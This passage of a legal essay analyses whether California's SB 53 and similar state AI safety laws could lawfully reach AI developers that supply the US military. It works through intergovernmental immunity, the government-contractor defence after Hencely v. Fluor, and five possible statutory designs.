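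On discrimination, GEO wanted the court to compare its centre with Washington's prisons, which did not have to meet these standards. The court chose psychiatric hospitals and residential treatment facilities instead, because they also hold people who are not serving a criminal sentence. It then sent the case back to the trial judge to compare the rules in detail. The choice of comparison may therefore decide a case like this before a court measures the burden the rules impose.

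The opinion mistakenly makes *Newsom* look more favourable to states than it was. The court said that "our opinion in Newsom" recognised states' historic power over health and safety in federal detention facilities, but the two sentences it quoted in support come from Murguia's dissent. The error probably didn't affect the result, because the majority had acknowledged a similar power when it discussed the 2019 inspection case.

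### Authority outside California

New York is in the Second Circuit, where the leading case on contractors seems to be *United States v. Town of Windsor* (1985). A town in Connecticut tried to enforce its building rules against companies working for the federal government. The court held that doing so "would have the same effect as direct enforcement against the Government". The majority in *Newsom* relied on this sentence, which would protect many contractors from neutral state laws if read broadly. But the decision came five years before *North Dakota*, and a company that cited it against New York would have to show that it was still good law after the later Supreme Court cases.

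In 2020, a trial court in the same circuit ruled on Connecticut's attempt to obtain documents from companies that managed federal student loans. According to Rubenstein, the judge held that the request conflicted with the federal Privacy Act and the companies' contracts. The ruling rested on preemption and does not bind other judges, but it suggests that a contractor may not be free to hand over federal information even if the state has the right to regulate the contractor.

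In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado considered inspection and reporting duties together in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Ryan* (2026). Colorado had passed a law for facilities that detain people in civil immigration proceedings, and GEO ran the only one in the state. The law required unannounced inspections at least every three months, at GEO's expense, with a penalty of up to $50,000 each time the company refused. It also required GEO to send the state a yearly report on matters such as the health of pregnant detainees and the building's temperature.

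Chief Judge Daniel Domenico found that the law probably discriminated against GEO as a federal contractor. Colorado argued that it was only bringing the centre into line with private prisons. He replied that no private prison had to comply with this law and that its penalties applied only to GEO. He blocked the new inspections until GEO's contract expired on 15 October 2026. The state and county could continue inspecting the centre under general health and safety laws, which GEO had not challenged.

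Domenico did not block the yearly report because GEO did not yet need protection from it. Colorado had to write detailed rules before the duty took effect, and it had no plans to start. His reasoning for what he did block would probably apply to the report too, since the reporting duty came from the same law and covered the same single facility.

Domenico distinguished *Inslee*, reasoning that Washington regulated similar facilities in much the same way. But those rules were in separate regulations for hospitals and treatment centres, which the Ninth Circuit took into account, while Domenico gave little weight to burdens that other Colorado laws imposed. His approach is also hard to reconcile with Stevens's in *North Dakota*, where the labelling rule mentioned only federal land and survived because of the wider regulatory system around it. A state can avoid this uncertainty by writing one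 law for everyone in an industry.

The Colorado court also described the doctrine too broadly. Domenico cited Stevens's opinion for the idea that a state may not directly regulate the federal government "or those with whom the federal government deals". Stevens wrote that a state may not discriminate against those businesses, and he upheld two rules that regulated them directly. The decision doesn't depend on this error, because Domenico found discrimination, but a contractor could quote his sentence to challenge a law that doesn't discriminate.

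The two courts also disagreed about GEO's contracts. In Colorado, as in Washington, GEO had agreed to follow the most stringent applicable standard. Domenico read this as a promise to obey general state laws that existed when GEO signed, not new ones aimed at the company. Rubenstein thinks courts should give more weight to such promises. He asks why a contract that incorporates state law cannot help to save that law if a federal contract can displace state law, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988).

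### Whether neutral laws can go too far

The main unresolved question is whether a state law can violate the federal government's immunity by interfering too much with federal operations, even if it binds the government's contractors but not the government itself and treats those contractors like everyone else. The Supreme Court justices divided on this question in 1990.

The Third Circuit is the most important recent court to answer yes, apart from the Ninth Circuit in *Newsom*. In *CoreCivic v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025), it struck down a law that prohibited state, local and private bodies from making or renewing contracts for immigration detention. According to Rubenstein, it did so because the federal government was the only buyer of this service, so the law destroyed the whole market, and because the court found that New Jersey had intended to obstruct federal detention.

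Murguia thought the Supreme Court had already rejected this approach in the Hanford case. The justices there described immunity as covering laws that regulate the federal government "directly" or discriminate, and they cited Stevens's opinion for that rule. The *Newsom* majority answered that the Hanford law was discriminatory, so the justices didn't need to decide whether immunity covers neutral laws, and that they don't usually settle a major question without saying so. The majority is right that the question remains open, but the Court's wording suggests that Murguia's answer is more likely.

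The best argument for the majority's position is that a state can stop federal work just as effectively by controlling the contractor as by controlling the agency. If ICE relies on private companies, a ban on those companies has much the same effect as a ban on ICE's own detention centres. If courts considered only whom a law names, a state could do indirectly what *McCulloch* prevents it from doing directly.

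Rubenstein replies that Congress is the right body to deal with heavy indirect burdens, because it can preempt any state law that gets in the way. Judges would otherwise have to decide how much interference is too much, with little to guide them. Stevens raised the same problem in 1990 when he asked whether a price increase of $5 a case would be enough. Brennan answered that judges already make similar decisions when they ask whether a state law obstructs the aims of Congress. They do, but in those cases they have a federal statute or policy to measure the obstruction against.

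Rubenstein also objects to the Third Circuit's search for a hostile motive. He points to *Davis v. Michigan* (1989), where the Supreme Court called the state's reasons for a discriminatory tax irrelevant. *Davis* supports him less than he suggests, because it shows that a good reason can't save a discriminatory law, not that a bad reason can't invalidate a neutral one. His practical objection is stronger, because legislators may vote for the same bill for different reasons.

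Rubenstein disagrees with both decisions but thinks their effect is limited because each concerned a ban on a whole category of contractor. That reading of *Newsom* is slightly too narrow, because the majority wrote that a licensing requirement for private detention companies, which is not a ban, would also have been invalid. The Ninth Circuit later applied similar reasoning in *United States v. King County* (2024), where a county had stopped companies at an airfield near Seattle from fuelling ICE's charter flights. These laws all interfered with the federal government's ability to use its chosen contractors.

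*Newsom* also does not protect contractors from every neutral law with heavy effects. GEO had asked the court to strike down any state law that "substantially interferes" with federal operations. The majority declined to adopt that test, partly because it could lead to arbitrary distinctions, and confirmed that states may enforce general laws that merely make federal work more expensive. *Inslee* is consistent with this, since GEO could obey Washington's rules and keep running the centre for ICE.

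If the Supreme Court sides with Murguia, a state law that interferes with federal hiring could still be preempted. Six of the eleven judges in *Newsom* found California's ban preempted as well, because Congress had told the Homeland Security secretary to "arrange for appropriate places of detention" and the ban took away the option the agency preferred. Murguia thought those words were too general to displace a state's power over health and safety. The choice between immunity and preemption therefore matters most when Congress has given an agency broad discretion to hire contractors and has not mentioned state law.

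## What a state could require of developers that sell to the military

Even a state law that complies with intergovernmental immunity can be unenforceable against a military supplier for other reasons. The supplier may have a defence because it followed government instructions, secrecy rules may forbid it to disclose information the state requires, or an act of Congress may shield it from penalties. These limits depend on what Congress or a federal agency has ordered, so they leave states more room to regulate than a general immunity for contractors would.

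### When a contractor can rely on government orders

Under the government-contractor defence, a company is not liable under state law for conduct that the federal government ordered or authorised. The Supreme Court set out the defence's modern form in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The government's contract required an outward-opening hatch, so the manufacturer could not have met both the contract's terms and the duty the father claimed under state law.

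The Court held that a supplier of military equipment has a defence to a claim about the equipment's design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. The defence generally doesn't cover an off-the-shelf product, because the government did not choose the feature that caused the harm.

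A developer that supplied its standard chatbot to GenAI.mil would therefore find the defence hard to use. It would have a stronger argument if it supplied a version made for the government. If the Defense Department told the developer to remove a particular filter and the removal led to harm, the developer could cite that instruction. A general request for fewer refusals would probably be too vague. The condition about warnings covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a company that never assessed a military use would have little to warn the department about.

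In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided by six votes to three on 22 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court limited the defence. Fluor worked for the Army at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, under a policy that contractors should hire as many Afghans as possible. Its subcontractor hired Ahmad Nayeb, whom the military had approved despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. In November 2016 Nayeb set off a suicide bomb on the base, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries.

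Army investigators put most of the blame on Fluor. The company had let Nayeb borrow tools that he didn't need for his job, and he used them to make the bomb. Base rules required that he be escorted, but on the day of the attack he went undetected for nearly an hour. Hencely sued for negligence under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit dismissed the case, holding that federal law displaced all such claims against contractors who took part in combat activities under military command, even those who had disobeyed the military.

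Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, found no basis for that rule in the Constitution, any statute or *Boyle*. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave them unsupervised. Thomas compared the case with an example in *Boyle*, in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. A state can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer can meet both that requirement and the government's specification.

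Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the Constitution gives the power to wage war only to the federal government, and that this grant alone displaces any state law that substantially interferes with that power. Fluor planned to defend itself by blaming the Army, so a jury might judge the decision to let a former Taliban member onto the base. Lawyers could demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. Contractors might also hesitate to follow military directions if they feared a lawsuit years later.

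Thomas replied that courts had never treated the war powers as a bar to every claim arising from a war. In 1804, for example, the Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship under orders that went beyond what Congress had allowed. Congress can also choose to protect contractors, as it has for those who carry out atomic weapons tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) suggests that Congress could pass a similar law for combat activities.

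*Hencely* concerned compensation for an injury, so it bears only indirectly on disclosure duties. In an injury case, a jury decides after the fact whether the government ordered what the contractor did. A duty to assess risk applies before anything has gone wrong, and the government would seldom order a developer not to assess risk. A defence based on government orders would therefore rarely excuse a missing assessment, though it might excuse a failure to publish if the government had ordered secrecy. Disclosure duties also raise a free-speech question that negligence claims do not.

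The most useful part of the opinion for a state is Thomas's more general statement that, unless a statute provides otherwise, states may regulate federal contractors "on the same terms as any private company", even if that indirectly burdens federal activities. He applied this to the military by citing *Penn Dairies*, the wartime milk case. The statement makes it harder to argue, as the Ninth Circuit majority did in *Newsom*, that a neutral law can violate immunity by interfering too much with federal work. But *Hencely* doesn't mention *Newsom*, and lower courts in California may treat *Newsom* as binding until the Ninth Circuit reconsiders it.

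### Secrecy, compulsory orders and federal courts

A contractor may share classified information only with people who have the right clearance and need it for their work, and revealing some kinds of it to anyone else is a crime. A state therefore could not enforce a requirement that a developer send classified details to an uncleared state official. A standard Defense Department clause also prohibits a contractor from releasing unclassified information about its contract without approval, unless the information is already public. In a direct contract, this restriction could trigger SB 53's contract-conflict clause.

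These rules restrict disclosure, so a developer can comply with them and still assess a model. Staff with clearances could test a government version on a classified network and leave the results there. The state could require the developer to confirm that it had done the assessment, but the state would have no way to check the quality.

Congress has sometimes given intelligence work stronger protection from the states. In 2006 officials in several states began asking telephone companies whether they had given customers' records to the NSA. The federal government sued to stop them, but in 2007 a federal judge in San Francisco declined to block the inquiries. The following year Congress barred states from investigating an "electronic communication service provider" over its alleged assistance to an intelligence agency, or from requiring the provider to disclose that assistance.

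That statute might apply to some AI sales. Its definition of a provider includes companies that offer remote computing services to the public, and its definition of assistance ends with "another form of assistance". A developer that supplied a hacking model to the NSA could argue that no state may make it disclose the sale. Nobody appears to have tested this argument, and Congress was thinking of surveillance when it wrote the statute. If a court accepted the argument, the statute would limit what developers had to disclose to states, even if California repealed the exclusion. It would not stop a state from requiring a private assessment.

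The Defense Production Act, which lets the President require companies to accept and prioritize defence orders, offers another kind of protection. Under section 707, nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with such an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the act against Anthropic, and had ordered a new model within days, the company could have invoked section 707 against a penalty for missing SB 53's publication deadline. Section 707 would have been less useful if the order had left enough time to comply with SB 53 as well. It does not apply to agreements that developers have signed voluntarily.

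A developer might also move a state's lawsuit to federal court. A state attorney general's suit under state law usually stays in state court, even if the defendant has a federal defence. But a company that acts under a federal officer can move the suit if it relates to that work and the company has a plausible federal defence. In *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the Supreme Court held that merely complying with federal regulation is not enough, but it distinguished contractors that help the government produce something it needs. A developer sued over a model it had adapted for the Defense Department would have a good chance of qualifying.

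Moving a case to federal court would not change the law that applies, but it could matter under SB 53 because a federal judge would decide whether a military operation was "lawful". California filed its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in San Francisco Superior Court. That suit is a poor candidate for removal on this ground because, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, it concerns how the company secured and monitored its own testing.

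### Five possible laws

The cases offer some guidance on what else California could have enacted or could enact now. No court has ruled on any of these designs for AI developers, so the conclusions in this table are predictions.

| Design | Immunity | Preemption | Contractor defence | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. SB 53 with the exclusion deleted | Passes | Secret details and some incident reports would give way | Rarely applies | Mostly valid; high confidence |
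| 2. Every developer assesses every class of customer | Passes if federal customers attract no extra duties | As for design 1 | Applies if the state demands a change to something the government specified | Probably valid; moderate confidence |
| 3. Only military suppliers have the duty | Fails as discrimination | Secondary | Rarely applies | Probably invalid; high confidence |
| 4. Ban on supplying a model for a named military use | Fails under *Newsom* | Probably fails | Applies if the government ordered the use | Invalid; very high confidence |
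| 5. Conditions on the state's own purchases | Passes if the state acts as a buyer | Fails if the state uses its purchases to punish federal work | Irrelevant | Valid if tied to what the state buys; high confidence |

### Laws that cover all developers

If California deleted the exclusion, SB 53 would still apply only to developers and would treat them the same regardless of who their customers were. All nine justices accepted a general reporting duty in *North Dakota*, and *Hencely* strengthens that precedent. The Defense Department could still buy any model it wanted, because SB 53 sets no risk limits and gives no state official the power to approve a sale.

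The federal government's best objection would be that California was making companies study how the armed forces fight. *North Dakota* is weaker support for California on this point because it concerned commercial matters, not operations. But the developer would be assessing its own product, with whatever information it had. Any delay to a sale would be an indirect burden of the kind that *Hencely* allows. A challenger would have a stronger case if the delay were long and came during a war, and Alito's reasoning would support that challenge.

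The duty to report incidents is more vulnerable. Without the exclusion, a developer whose model caused a disaster during a lawful cyberattack would have to report the disaster to California within 15 days of discovering it. The report would describe a military operation as well as a product. If the details were classified, federal secrecy law would override the duty. Even if nothing was classified, I would be only moderately confident that the duty would stand.

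Deleting the exclusion would also spare developers from deciding whether a military operation was lawful. It would not guarantee that they looked closely at government versions of their models, because a company could still argue that one assessment covered every customer.

The second design addresses that problem by requiring each large developer to assess the risk from every class of customer it supplies, such as the general public, businesses, foreign governments and federal agencies. A statute that names the federal government is not discriminatory if it imposes the same duty for the other classes. But a legislature could reduce the legal risk further by not naming any class of customer, and instead requiring a separate assessment whenever any customer receives a version with weaker safeguards or more powerful tools.

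Under the Ninth Circuit's 2019 ruling on detention inspections, the state could require developers to answer a question about a federal agency only if it required them to answer an equivalent question about other customers. The statute should also require only information that the developer has or can reasonably obtain. Otherwise a developer could violate the statute because an agency refused to explain its plans, and the state would in effect be pressuring the agency.

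This second law would also have to be limited to assessment. If the Defense Department had specified a model without a certain filter and California ordered the developer to restore it, the developer could not comply with both. The helicopter hatch in *Boyle* presented the same kind of conflict. California's order would also resemble the Santa Susana cleanup law in *Boeing*, which replaced federal standards with the state's own. I am less confident about this design than the first because more depends on drafting and the duty would require more detailed work on federal uses.

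Existing rules on honesty could back either law. Rubenstein notes that consumer-protection laws apply to contractors that advertise compliance with federal detention standards but do not meet them. By the same reasoning, a state could probably sue a developer that falsely claimed to have tested its government versions.

### Laws aimed at military sales

A legislature might leave SB 53 unchanged and pass a separate law requiring only Defense Department suppliers to assess military risks. Like Washington's compensation rule for Hanford workers, that law would probably fail because it would burden companies for dealing with the federal government.

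California could reply that developers already have to assess the risks from their other customers, so the new law would only treat military sales the same way. Stevens's opinion in *North Dakota* gives that argument some support because he looked at the state's whole regulatory system. But in August 2026 the federal court in Colorado gave little weight to a similar argument about detention centres. California would have no good reason to risk losing in court, since it could impose much the same duty by deleting the exclusion.

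A ban would be even harder to defend in court. If California prohibited developers from supplying a model for weapons that select and attack people without human approval, it would stop the Defense Department from using its chosen supplier, which is what the Ninth Circuit objected to in *Newsom*. Extending the ban to every buyer would do little to help, because private companies have no lawful use for such weapons. The federal government would still be almost the only customer affected, as it was when the Third Circuit struck down New Jersey's law on immigration detention.

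The ban would probably fail even if the Supreme Court rejected *Newsom*. A federal contract for the prohibited use would require what the state forbade, and the *Hencely* majority distinguished Fluor's case from that kind of conflict. If the President used the Defense Production Act to order the developer to supply the model, the developer would also have the statutory shield. Anthropic was free to refuse to sell Claude for autonomous weapons, although it faced serious consequences for doing so, but a state can't require developers to refuse.

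### Conditions on the state's own purchases

States have more freedom as customers than as regulators. Rubenstein argues that states can require bidders to disclose all active government contracts or certify that they meet specified standards, and that such conditions are safest if they apply uniformly. A state can also control its own institutions. In *McHenry County v. Raoul* (2022), the Seventh Circuit upheld an Illinois law that barred state and local bodies from holding immigration detainees for the federal government. By the same reasoning, California could probably bar its public agencies from adapting AI models for weapons.

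Governor Gavin Newsom used this purchasing power after the Defense Department excluded Anthropic. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which he signed on 30 March, gave state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. In these certifications, companies would explain how they prevent misuse of their technology, including illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations through surveillance or detention. The order doesn't mention catastrophic risk, but its list is not exhaustive, so the departments could have added it.

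The order also requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds a designation improper, the state will issue guidance so that its departments can keep buying from the company. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb warns that such purchases could face legal challenges because of the federal decision. I think a challenge would be weak, because the statutes used against Anthropic govern federal purchasing, and California's use of Claude in its own offices would not require any federal agency to use it.

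A third part of the order is riskier. It calls for reforms to keep the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. In 2000 it struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders for doing business with Burma. These cases and the rule against discrimination would support a challenge if California refused to buy from a developer for selling to the US military.

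A safer condition would require every AI vendor to show that it had assessed each version of the model it was offering to the state. The state would learn little about military versions this way. A broader condition could cover every version a vendor supplies to anyone, but a court might see it as regulating the vendor's other business. Purchasing conditions also bind only companies that want to sell to the state. Policy sources told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the order might have little legal force but would still influence companies, because they all want to do business with California.

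### A constitutional limit or a cautious choice

The exclusion for the federal government's "lawful activity" may be meant to state what the Constitution already requires. Its wording fits the first part of the immunity test, under which California could not make the Defense Department assess a model or let state inspectors onto a classified network.

But the exclusion removes duties from private developers, and the first design suggests that California could have kept most of those duties. It could have met the constitutional concern with a much narrower sentence stating that the act imposed no duties on federal agencies and required nobody to disclose classified information. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had no exclusion, and the FRONTIER Act has one although Congress doesn't need it.

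The exclusion was more likely a cautious choice, and it was easier to defend in September 2025 than it is now. *Newsom* was binding in California, and several federal appeals courts gave military contractors the broad protection that *Hencely* later rejected. New York adopted the exclusion less than a month before *Hencely*. Illinois enacted its version three months after the ruling, which suggests that by then states were following a shared template more than current case law.

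California legislators also had a political reason for caution. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the idea was sure to return. A bill that appeared to supervise the armed forces would have given its opponents a national security argument. No legislative record confirms that this motivated the exclusion, so I have only moderate confidence that it did. I am more confident that the Constitution did not require an exclusion this broad.

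Soon after SB 53 became law, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, her memo named three grounds for its lawsuits: state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, existing federal regulations override them, or they are otherwise illegal. A claim of immunity could fall under the third ground.

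An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. The law firm Manatt, in *The Coming AI Preemption War*, expected the task force to attack SB 53 with other arguments:

- Compulsory disclosures and safeguards violate the First Amendment.
- State rules place too great a burden on interstate commerce.
- The computing threshold is arbitrary and intrudes on federal national security and industrial policy.

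The exclusion does not answer the first two. It helps a little with the third, because California can say that it left the government's own security work alone. Without the exclusion, the United States could also sue in its own name over a specific interference with military supply and support the claim with evidence from commanders. That would be a more sympathetic case than a general complaint about regulation.

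So far the Justice Department has concentrated on Colorado. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI sued over the state's law on discrimination by AI systems on 9 April 2026, and the department joined two weeks later, arguing that the law violated equal protection. Trump's order had named no other state law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled on it. Under an agreed court order, the state can't yet enforce the replacement, but Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) notes that the order does not invalidate the statute.

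As far as public reports show, nobody had challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court by the end of November 2026. The nearest threat is xAI's suit against AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The case went to the Ninth Circuit, where a ruling could undermine AI disclosure laws in general, according to legal experts interviewed for Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The same reasoning could be used against SB 53 with or without its exclusion for lawful federal activity.

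New York may provide the next test. On 17 November, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January. The lack of a suit so far is weak evidence that the exclusion has prevented conflict with the federal government, because the Justice Department chose its first target because of discrimination rules unrelated to the military.
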